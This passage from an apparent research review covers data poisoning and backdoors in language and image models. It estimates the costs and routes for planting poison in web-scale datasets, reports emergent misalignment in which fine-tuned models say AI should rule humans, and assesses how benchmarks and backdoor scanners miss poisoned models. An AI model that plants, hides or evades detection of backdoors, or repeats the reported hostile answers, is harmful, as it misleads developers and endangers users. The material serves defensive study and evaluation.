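|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolete bird names | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a task's grading | Gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
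| Digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Classifies patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The second row shows the least dramatic result, and an untrained model already gave such answers 4.3% of the time. But all the training sets in that experiment had 970 examples, so the mixture that reached 15.7% contained only a fifth as much poison as the set that reached 6.7%.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model that has two features, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). The two always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the data doesn't show which one goes with the German-speaking trait. Training tends to make small changes to the model, and because the task makes up much more of each example than the name does, a small change to how the model handles the task is enough to fit the data. The model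 therefore associates the trait with the task. The test questions contain the name but not the task, so the trait doesn't appear.

Clean examples contain the same task without the trait, so the task can't be responsible for the trait, which leaves the name. Similarly, someone who has eaten peanuts only in curry, and was ill every time, can't tell which of the two caused the illness. Eating a few curries without peanuts and staying well would point to the peanuts.

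If this is right, the effect should depend on the clean data resembling the poison, and it did. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data reduced the German answers to zero. In the digit experiment, adding more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead of clean digits from 0 to 4 reduced the error rate to 6.2%. The number of poisoned examples still mattered. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the trait. At very low poison rates, more clean data weakened the effect again.

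The explanation also suggests why Souly and colleagues saw no such effect. In one of their fine-tuning experiments, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. The data always included as many harmful requests paired with refusals, without the trigger, as poisoned requests with it. In the language-switching experiment, the clean data consisted of ordinary questions with English answers, and even the smallest dataset had hundreds of them. Both experiments had the contrast from the start, so more clean data couldn't add much.

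Poisoned data tested alone can look far weaker than it is. A developer might fine-tune a small model on a suspicious dataset, see nothing wrong, and then mix the same dataset with harmless examples that complete the backdoor. Estimates of how much poisoned data an attack needs should therefore come from tests on several mixtures, including some with clean examples of the same kind as the poison. It is unclear how often this matters in practice, because Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models rather than pretraining them, and mostly used a single trigger.

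### What attackers know and control

An attack that needs 250 poisoned documents can work only if the attacker can get that many into the training data. Experiments that measure how much poisoned data an attack needs don't test whether an attacker could place it there.

An early attempt to describe attackers' limits systematically came from Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* The letters of FAIL stand for four things:

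- **Features:** which properties of the data the attacker knows the victim's system uses.
- **Algorithm:** how much the attacker knows about the learning method.
- **Instances:** which of the victim's training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

Attackers with incomplete knowledge had to prepare their poison on a substitute model, and it might not work on the victim's model. Suciu and colleagues measured success on both. In one test against a detector of malicious Android apps, an attacker with limited knowledge of the detector's features succeeded 79% of the time on the substitute and 3% on the victim. Against image classifiers, attackers with limited knowledge of the features succeeded 87% of the time on the substitute and 63% on the victim, and hiding the network's design from them did little to protect the victim.

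These are old results for classifiers, but the four questions are still useful. Souly and colleagues used gibberish documents that didn't depend on any details of the victim's model, so the attacker needed to know almost nothing about it. The demanding assumption was leverage, because the attacker had complete control over 250 training documents.

### What it costs to alter a web-scale dataset

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how an outsider might get that control. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. If a domain name on the list expires, whoever buys it can choose what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that someone could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets, by buying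 domains costing $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

To see whether people still downloaded these lists, they bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests, without serving any images. They identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

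This evidence is unusually complete because the same paper covers the price, the access and the effect on a model. But the researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. In one older dataset, a single domain fitted the pattern of an attack, but it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

Their second estimate concerns Wikipedia, which regularly publishes complete copies of itself that AI developers use for training. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but if they undo an edit after a copy is made, the edit stays in that copy. From past editing records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles. They didn't account for editing limits or account bans, and they say that such large rates are unlikely ever to happen. But if the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share, an attacker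 would need far fewer articles. English Wikipedia has around seven million, and 250 of them is less than 0.004%.

Some of this has changed since 2023. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, began publishing cryptographic hashes, which reveal any change to an image. The most popular download tool can now check these hashes. Zhang and colleagues still describe the $60 attack on LAION-400M in the present tense, but it should fail against anyone who checks the hashes.

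Hashes give incomplete protection. Three large datasets released after the warning came without them. Checking hashes also discards harmless images that websites have resized or re-encoded. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million exactly matched the originals. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Hashes also can't protect a fresh crawl of the web, because there are no trusted originals to compare against.

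### From a web page to a training set

Most pretraining text comes from such crawls, which developers then filter. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would survive the whole process. They looked at public comments, which let people add text to pages they don't own, and multiplied three probabilities:

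$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The inclusion rate of about 0.13% per page tried is calculated from three shares. The first is the share of pages with detected comments in a sample of 181,857 crawled pages. The second is the share of simulated comments that remained after software extracted the text from the page. The third is the share of those remaining comments that passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open dataset.

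At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which have no comments. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider trying that many feasible with automation. Advertisements did not work as a route because their content didn't appear in the text that crawlers saved.

The 0.13% estimate is probably too high for many real cases. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, so the estimate leaves out spam protection that isn't visible in a saved page. It also relies on one set of filters, and companies keep most of their own filters private.

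Combining it with the 250-document result is even less reliable, because the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. The attacks also differ. When Graf and colleagues added a processing step in which a language model rewrites the training text, it removed gibberish-style poison but kept about two thirds of the planted claims.

Their own training experiments give a better idea of what short comments can do. They pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, then checked which company the model rated more highly in new comparisons. At the lowest poison rate, 0.001% of tokens, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5% to 63.7% before any fine-tuning. That is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of average length. At an inclusion rate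 of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages to place that many. Smaller amounts might also have an effect, but Graf and colleagues didn't test them.

Fine-tuning attacks can succeed with far fewer poisoned examples, as the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo show, but developers choose fine-tuning data more carefully, so the examples are harder to insert. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who write this data, but acknowledge that researchers have studied whether this is feasible much less than they have for poisoning the web.

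## Collateral damage: what else changes in the poisoned model

A poisoned model can do exactly what the attacker wanted and still differ from a clean model in ways the attacker never intended. Collateral damage is any change in the model's behaviour outside the cases the attacker aimed at. Researchers usually look for it by measuring clean performance, which is how well the poisoned model does on ordinary inputs compared with an unpoisoned model. In simplified notation, Fendley and colleagues define the score of a single model as

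$$C(M) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P\big(M(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here the $x_i$ are $N$ ordinary test inputs, $y_i$ is the correct answer to each, and $P$ scores one output. For a classifier, $P$ is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, so $C$ is accuracy. Generated text has no such obvious score, so researchers have used perplexity, the overlap between a generated summary and a reference summary, and the political slant of the answers.

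The damage is the clean model's score on $P$ minus the poisoned model's, so it depends on what $P$ measures. Poisoning can shift the political slant of a model's summaries without making them less accurate, so Fendley and colleagues allow for several clean performance scores instead of one.

### Near-trigger accuracy

Near-trigger accuracy is the share of near-trigger inputs, like those in the language-switch experiment, on which the model behaves normally. Suppose that one message in 10,000 contains a phrase resembling the trigger, and the model misfires on 5% of those. A chatbot that receives 10 million messages a day would misfire on about 50 messages a day from innocent users, some of whom would complain. An imprecise backdoor is also easier for a defender to find, because a rough guess at the trigger is enough to activate it.

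Near-trigger accuracy stayed high when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. So did what they call clean accuracy, the share of requests without any trigger on which the backdoor doesn't activate. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score 100% on both measures, so they also ran standard tests of general ability. The poisoned model did about as well on these as a model fine-tuned without poison.

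### Damage to a subgroup

Averages can hide severe damage to a small group. Imagine a model that reads medical scans, with 10,000 test scans, of which 2% come from one group of patients:

| Patients | Scans | Correct before poisoning | Correct after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small group | 200 | 180 (90%) | 90 (45%) |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 8,820 (90%) | 8,810 (89.9%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 8,900 (89%) |

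Overall accuracy falls by one percentage point, while accuracy on the small group falls by half. On a test set of 1,000 scans, a one-point fall is about one standard error, so a developer could easily attribute it to chance.

Reporting accuracy for each group would reveal the problem if the developer picked the right groups. Scans can be divided by age, sex, ethnicity, hospital, type of machine or any combination of these. With only 1,000 test scans, this group would contribute 20, and a developer who checks a hundred groups of that size will find a few that look bad by chance.

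*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical case of this kind. An insider adds 250 poisoned images to a training set of one million, and the model trained on it misses early lung cancers, mostly in certain demographic groups. The errors look like familiar health care disparities, so nobody investigates for years. If the insider meant to harm those patients, the missed cancers are the goal of the attack, not collateral damage. Either way, a developer would find the errors by breaking the results down by group.

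### Why accuracy tests miss covert attacks

A covert attacker wants as little collateral damage as possible, because a drop in ordinary performance may lead the developer to inspect the data or discard the model. The smaller the damage, the less a defender learns from testing ordinary performance. Suppose 95% of clean models and 94% of backdoored models pass an accuracy test, and a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor. If the model passes, the developer should lower that estimate to 9.9%.

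Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared a covert attack with an indiscriminate one. They trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits (from a dataset called MNIST) and on 8,000 pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and tested each on 2,000 more. For the indiscriminate attack, they flipped labels, giving randomly chosen training images a random wrong label. For the backdoor, they used a small white square as the trigger. They poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. These are the losses of clean accuracy at 20%, in percentage points:

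| Attack and dataset | Logistic regression | Linear support vector machine | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, digits | 7.05 | 4.95 | 0.75 |
| Label flipping, clothing | 5.00 | 6.00 | 0.20 |
| Backdoor, digits | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| Backdoor, clothing | 0.95 | 3.30 | 0.10 |

At every poison rate, the backdoor succeeded on 96.7% to 100% of triggered images. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 points on the digits and 3.3 points on the clothing, and a few backdoored models did slightly better than the clean ones. With 2,000 test images and a single random seed, most of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance.

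Khan and Abusaqer conclude that label flipping shows up in standard metrics and backdoors mostly don't. That is true of the two linear classifiers, but the random forest hardly changed under either attack. The forest combined the votes of 100 decision trees, which probably cancelled out most of the random labelling errors. The backdoored support vector machine lost more accuracy on the clothing pictures than the random forest did with a fifth of its labels wrong. So a small loss of accuracy doesn't show which attack took place, or whether there was one. The experiment is also very different from work on language models, where backdoors have worked at poison rates thousands of times lower.

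### False medical knowledge that benchmarks missed

The same problem is more serious when the poison is false medical claims. Alber and colleagues at New York University tested this in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to the technology site TechSpot, they started from the Pile, a public dataset for training language models, and chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of the documents in the Pile mention these topics. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles, used them to replace 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields, and trained models on the altered data.

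The poisoned models gave more false answers on the targeted topics. They also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the researchers hadn't targeted, which is collateral damage in the strict sense.

The team then reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, and harmful answers to adversarial prompts still increased by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information. The two figures can both be right, since the first is an increase and the second a total. The increase is the better measure of the poison's effect, but how serious it is depends on whether 4.8% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If it is relative, a model that used to give 100 harmful answers would now give about 105. If it is in percentage points, the poisoned model would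 give 48 more harmful answers for every 1,000 prompts.

On five standard medical benchmarks, the poisoned models scored about the same as the control models, so a hospital that chose a model by its benchmark scores would have had no reason to reject the poisoned ones.

The team poisoned copies of the Pile, not the training data of GPT-4 or Llama 2. NYU Langone, the health system where the team works, makes the attack sound larger by describing it as aimed at popular models "such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2". For the largest Llama 2 model, the team only estimated what an attack would take: 40,000 false articles, at a cost of less than $100. At about 500 tokens per article, that is 0.001% of the model's 2 trillion training tokens. The estimate assumes that success depends on the share of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more for backdoors, but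 their result may not carry over to false medical claims, because the same dataset also contains true claims that contradict them.

A later study of fine-tuning gives more detail on how little benchmarks reveal. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to real patient notes. After training on clean answers, the model recommended vaccination in 99.5% of cases. After training on answers that discouraged it, the rate was 20.4%. They repeated the experiment with two other harmful aims, and gave all six models three common medical benchmarks:

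| What the poisoned answers promoted | MedQA, clean → poisoned | MedMCQA, clean → poisoned | PubMedQA, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding vaccines | 81.9% → 78.9% | 73.6% → 69.9% | 64.3% → 62.3% |
| Dangerous drug combinations | 80.8% → 80.2% | 73.1% → 71.7% | 67.7% → 61.2% |
| Unnecessary tests | 80.2% → 81.5% | 72.4% → 72.7% | 61.6% → 64.3% |

Yang and colleagues describe the differences as negligible. This slightly understates them, because two of the drops (3.7 points on MedMCQA and 6.5 on PubMedQA) are more than three times their standard error. But a developer would notice them only by comparing the poisoned model with a clean model fine-tuned on the same task. For example, the model that recommended dangerous drug combinations scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, which looks ordinary next to the 61.6% that one of the clean models scored.

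Benchmarks like these mostly test whether a model can pick the right answer to an exam question. Finding the harm requires asking the model for the kind of advice that patients and doctors want, on the topics the poison affects. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends supplementing benchmarks with specific tests for adversarial misinformation and checking outputs against medical knowledge bases.

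### When narrow poison causes broad misbehaviour

In the medical experiment, the damage spread from some medical topics to others, but it can spread much further. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave practically no such answers. Broad misbehaviour caused by training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

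The broad misbehaviour didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced the effect without any code, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned.

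This side effect is unwelcome for an attacker who wants only to plant insecure code. If each answer to an ordinary question has a 20% chance of being hostile, a tester who asks 20 questions has only about a 1% chance ($0.8^{20}$) of seeing nothing wrong. The insecure code might have gone unnoticed, but a chatbot that tells its users AI should be in charge will attract attention quickly.

A trigger can hide the spread too. Betley and colleagues trained another version in which the insecure code appeared only after a trigger. The model misbehaved on about half of the test questions with the trigger and on fewer than 0.1% without it. A tester who asks 20 questions without the trigger therefore has at least a 98% chance of seeing no misbehavior.

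It is uncertain how often a real attack would spread like this. All 6,000 coding examples were bad, whereas an outsider would normally control only a small part of a fine-tuning dataset. Smaller shares can still have some effect, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiment with answers that cheat on a task's grading, where only a fifth of the data was poisoned. Spread helps a defender only if someone tests for the behaviour that has spread. The medical models gave harmful advice beyond their targeted topics, but this did not show up in their scores on five benchmarks.

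### When general damage is the aim

Some people want to poison AI models specifically to make them worse. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, gives website owners links they can add to their pages to lead AI companies' crawlers to faulty data. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous insider said that the project's members work for major US AI companies and that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

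The idea of collateral damage doesn't fit Poison Fountain well. If the attacker is aiming at everything a model does, no change counts as collateral damage, however broad the attack's effects. Researchers can still measure clean performance without knowing what the attacker wanted, though a five-point fall would be a serious failure for someone planting a backdoor and a success for Poison Fountain.

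General damage is probably much harder to cause than a backdoor. Khan and Abusaqer mislabelled a fifth of the training data, and this lowered a classifier's accuracy by at most about seven percentage points. For language models, Halder and colleagues found that general damage shrinks as the poison rate falls, so clean data dilutes it. Even 0.1% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens would be about 6 million documents as long as those Souly and colleagues used. Public code already contains many bugs, and models still learn to program from it.

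Severe damage is also easy to notice. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) said it's fairly easy to detect a model that doesn't respond at all, and harder to detect one that is "just handicapped". A developer who sees a new model do badly on standard tests can keep the old one in service while looking for the cause. The attack would then waste the company's time and computing power, but the damaged model would never reach users.

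No one has published a measurement of Poison Fountain's effect on a trained model. Landymore doubts whether many websites will take part and whether the data will get past the companies' filters. The examples from other campaigns are false search summaries. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses data poisoning, and reports that misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews described an invented cat that wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese. Both systems summarise web pages, so retrieval contamination is a likelier explanation than poisoned training data, and the false summaries are not evidence that anyone has "lobotomised" a model.

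Critics have two main complaints about such campaigns. Wilkowski accepts that people can often manipulate AI systems, but finds it hard to see this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content online. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage", here in the everyday sense of harm to bystanders. People who ask a chatbot about a medicine, or who run software a programmer wrote with its help, didn't choose how the model was trained, and many couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

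Users are most exposed when the damage is too small to achieve what the campaigners want. The campaigners hope to make the model useless, but a developer is unlikely to release a useless model, so users would mostly be safe. If the model becomes only slightly worse, the developer may not notice and may release it. A fall of one percentage point in accuracy adds 10 million wrong answers for every billion questions.

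## Detectability: would anyone notice the data or the model?

Researchers often call an attack "stealthy" when the poisoned model does as well as a clean one on ordinary inputs. Fendley and colleagues found that papers on poisoning also use the word when the poisoned text is hard to spot, when the attack needs very little poisoned text, or when the poisoned examples are correctly labeled.

An attack can be hard to notice in one way and easy to notice in another. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments were a tiny share of the training data, but they contained gibberish that anyone who opened one would have noticed. Using correct labels can also require more poison. In one attack that Fendley and colleagues review, poisoning 0.145% of the data with wrong labels was enough for a 90% success rate, but the attack needed 1.5% with correct labels.

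A defender can look for poisoning in the data before training, in the trained model, or in the model's behaviour while people are using it. These checks need different measures, and one kind of check may miss an attack that another catches easily.

### Scoring the data

Fendley and colleagues define "input stealthiness" as the average naturalness of the poisoned examples. In simplified notation,

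$$\text{IS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(x_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of poisoned examples and $S$ scores each one from 0 to 1 for a property such as grammar or fluency. The average can hide the examples that matter most. If 240 documents score 1 and ten score 0, the result is 0.96, but a reviewer who finds one of the ten may go looking for the rest. Fluency is also different from truth. The false medical articles that GPT-3.5 wrote for the New York University study would probably get high scores, while plenty of clumsy but honest web pages would not.

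A second measure concerns labels. Fendley and colleagues call it human label disagreement and define it as

$$\text{HLD} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(\ell_i, x_i)$$

where $I$ is 1 if a person would give the example $x_i$ the same label $\ell_i$ that the attacker gave it, and 0 otherwise. Despite its name, this formula counts agreements. It is also a total, so it grows with the number of poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker poisons 200 film reviews and human raters agree with 150 of the labels. The formula gives 150, although the raters disagreed with 50 labels, or 25%. The share of disagreements, $1 - \text{HLD}/n$, would fit the name better and make attacks of different sizes comparable.

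Most papers describe an attack only as "clean-label" or "dirty-label", because collecting human labels takes a lot of work. The measure doesn't apply to pretraining text, which has no labels. Both measures also depend only on the poisoned examples, but Clarke and colleagues showed that some poisoned data looks harmless until a developer mixes it with clean data.

### A detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

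A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean items wrongly flagged, because a check that flags everything catches every attack. For example, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, fine-tuned models to insert chosen content whenever they performed a certain task, such as naming a particular country when writing short verses. The attack needed no trigger. They then gave their check the task to examine, and it searched the answers for recurring words.

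One version of the check caught 107 of 108 poisoned models but also flagged 28 of 30 clean ones. A second version, which ignored words that the original model also used, caught 64 of the same poisoned models and raised no false alarms. A measure of detectability is therefore meaningful only for a particular attack and a particular check, at a stated false-alarm rate.

Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but a defender has to pick one. The stricter version of Sun and colleagues' check had an AUROC of 0.982, yet it caught only 59% of the poisoned models at the threshold they used.

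The false-alarm rate also depends on which clean models the researchers test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a check whose published false-alarm rate came from models all trained the same way. The check flagged two of six clean models from a run with different training settings. After a correction, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run.

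A scanner's false-alarm rate can depend on which verdicts count as flagging a file. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) can rate a file as backdoored, suspicious or clean. It rated four of the five poisoned files as backdoored, and the fifth and all 17 unpoisoned files as suspicious. Its false-alarm rate is therefore 100% if "suspicious" counts as an alarm and zero if it doesn't.

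### The base-rate problem

Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, including 250 poisoned ones, and a filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. The filter finds 225 of the poisoned documents, but it also flags about 100,000 clean ones. In general, with $N$ documents, $k$ of them poisoned, a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of flags that are correct is

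$$\frac{dk}{dk + f(N-k)} = \frac{225}{225 + 99{,}999.75} \approx 0.22\%$$

Only about one in 445 flagged documents is poisoned. Reading all the flagged documents at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 444,000.

The developer could also delete every flagged document without reading any of them. This would remove 0.1% of the clean data and leave 25 poisoned documents in the training set. Since Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack failed even with 100 documents, the filter would probably have stopped it. But nobody would know that there had been an attack, so nobody would warn other developers or look for the culprit.

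Scanners for finished models face the same problem, which is hard to see in tests with equal numbers of clean and poisoned models. *EntropyScan* (2026) reports a detector for models that handle both images and text. In tests on 96 backdoored and 96 clean models, it caught 97.3% of the backdoors with no false alarms. With only 96 clean models, however, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). If one model in 1,000 on a sharing platform had a backdoor, a 3% rate would mean about 30 false alarms for every backdoor found.

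*Confidently Wrong* (2026) makes a related point about detectors of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. The risk in deployment changes with how common attacks are, even though a detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate stay the same.

### Scanning a finished model

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner for models whose parameters are available to download. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner works in four steps:

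1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different settings.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in these texts.
3. It ranks the strings by how much they act like a trigger. With a trigger in the prompt, the model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the other words, and its output becomes less random and differs from its usual answer.
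4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and measures whether the model's behaviour changes.

Sun and colleagues designed an audit for poisoning without a trigger. It compares the fine-tuned model with the original on 141 kinds of task, picks the three on which the two models' predictions differ most, and searches the answers for recurring new words.

A third approach, in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), gives a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning changed another model's parameters. The backdoors in that experiment replaced one internet address with another.

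| Check | Poisoning tested | Poisoned models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner, its makers' test | Fixed trigger | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 |
| Trigger scanner, outside test | Fixed trigger | 2 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| Trigger scanner, outside test | One task, no trigger | 0 of 18 | 0 of 8 |
| Comparison with the original model | One task, no trigger | 56 of 108 | 1 of 30 |
| Language model reading a summary | Replaced internet address | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |

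The first row combines the scanner's detection of 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence after the trigger and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. Half of the examples in the fixed-sentence training data were poisoned, which gives a model a lot to memorise, and all the backdoors came from fine-tuning. It is unclear whether the scanner would find a backdoor planted by 250 documents in a huge pretraining set. The test also included only 13 clean models, so it is hard to rule out a true rate of false alarms of up to about 20%.

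Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does. This is true of the first three steps, apart from some adjusted settings. In the last step, however, they used one test for fixed sentences and a program that looks for security flaws for insecure code. Someone who didn't suspect insecure code might not have run that program.

They left out variable triggers and triggers that depend on context. Microsoft's announcement of the scanner, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss other types of backdoor. The company recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

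Sun and colleagues ran the outside tests in the table. When the poisoning used no trigger, the scanner gave the poisoned models a median score of 0.14 and the clean ones 0.17. Its makers built the scanner to find triggers, so a clean result is weak evidence against other kinds of poisoning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

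Independent tests are important because detectors often do worse in them. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two rival detectors and got lower detection rates than the original papers claimed. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) used more than 30,000 models to test detectors that need no clean data, and found that these detectors fail on most pre-trained models, "leading to a false sense of security".

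The audit by Sun and colleagues worked much better on strong attacks than on weak ones. It identified the poisoned task for 45 of the 53 models that inserted the planted content in at least 60% of answers, but for only 11 of the other 55. It requires access to the original model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. When the researchers removed that task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Examining all 141 tasks in full didn't help, because the audit then flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and identified the poisoned task for only 16 of the poisoned ones.

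The language model that read summaries seems to have relied on real evidence of the backdoor. It flagged none of the 47 poisoned models when the researchers removed the lines that revealed the backdoor, but still flagged 41 when they removed the same number of other lines. When they told it that the replaced address was intentional, it flagged only one. A change in a model's parameters can look the same whether or not the owner wanted it, so a reviewer has to know what the model is supposed to do. The language model's 2.2% false-alarm rate would also be a burden in practice, because if one update in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about one flag in 27 would be correct.

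In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested what a realistic auditor could find and concluded that "no method reliably surfaces every backdoor". Their auditor has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Three methods that search for a trigger by optimisation never found it; they found strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons. Trying about 24,000 candidate strings one by one did find the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A real auditor's list might not include it, especially if it is a long phrase.

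A positive result can be much more convincing than a negative one. If a scanner recovers a working trigger, anyone with the model can try it and see the behaviour change, though this doesn't show who planted it. The value of a negative result depends on how reliably the scanner detects the kind of poisoning in question. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor. If the scanner catches 88% of such backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean scan lowers the estimate to about 1.3%, compared with 9.9% after the accuracy test in the earlier example. But if the developer is worried about poisoning without a trigger, a clean scan should leave the estimate close to 10%.

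### Flagging the behaviour in use

Unlike a scan, a monitor that checks messages while the model is in service doesn't require the defender to guess the trigger, because the backdoor does nothing until someone supplies it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore treats finding the trigger as a separate problem from detecting misbehaviour when it occurs.

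The best-known monitors of this kind are probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a 2024 experiment in which probes detected backdoor behaviour even though their training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the AUROC was above 99%, but cautions that the researchers built the backdoored models for the experiment and that other models may not show the same pattern. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also reports AUROC values above 0.94 for a simple trigger that the model had learned well, but detectors that rely on internal activity were worse at catching a trigger that depended on context.

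A monitor's false alarms interrupt users. *LoRAScan* (2026) measures this with a "benign pass rate" for ordinary prompts, alongside an "attack rejection rate" for triggered ones. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) set a monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5% and measured 5.2% to 7.6% on clean models. At these rates, a chatbot with 10 million messages a day would get at least 500,000 false alarms, far too many to block outright or pass to human reviewers.

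### Counting only undetected successes

Some researchers combine success and detection in one number. The idea comes from work on adversarial inputs, which fool a finished model without any tampering with its training. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) proposed an "undetected rate", the share of attacks that succeed and that the detector misses, and plotted it against the false-alarm rate. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) multiplied the attack success rate by the detector's miss rate. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *DA³*, brought the idea to language models as the non-detectable attack success rate. In simplified notation,

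$$\text{NASR}_k = \frac{S - D_k}{N}$$

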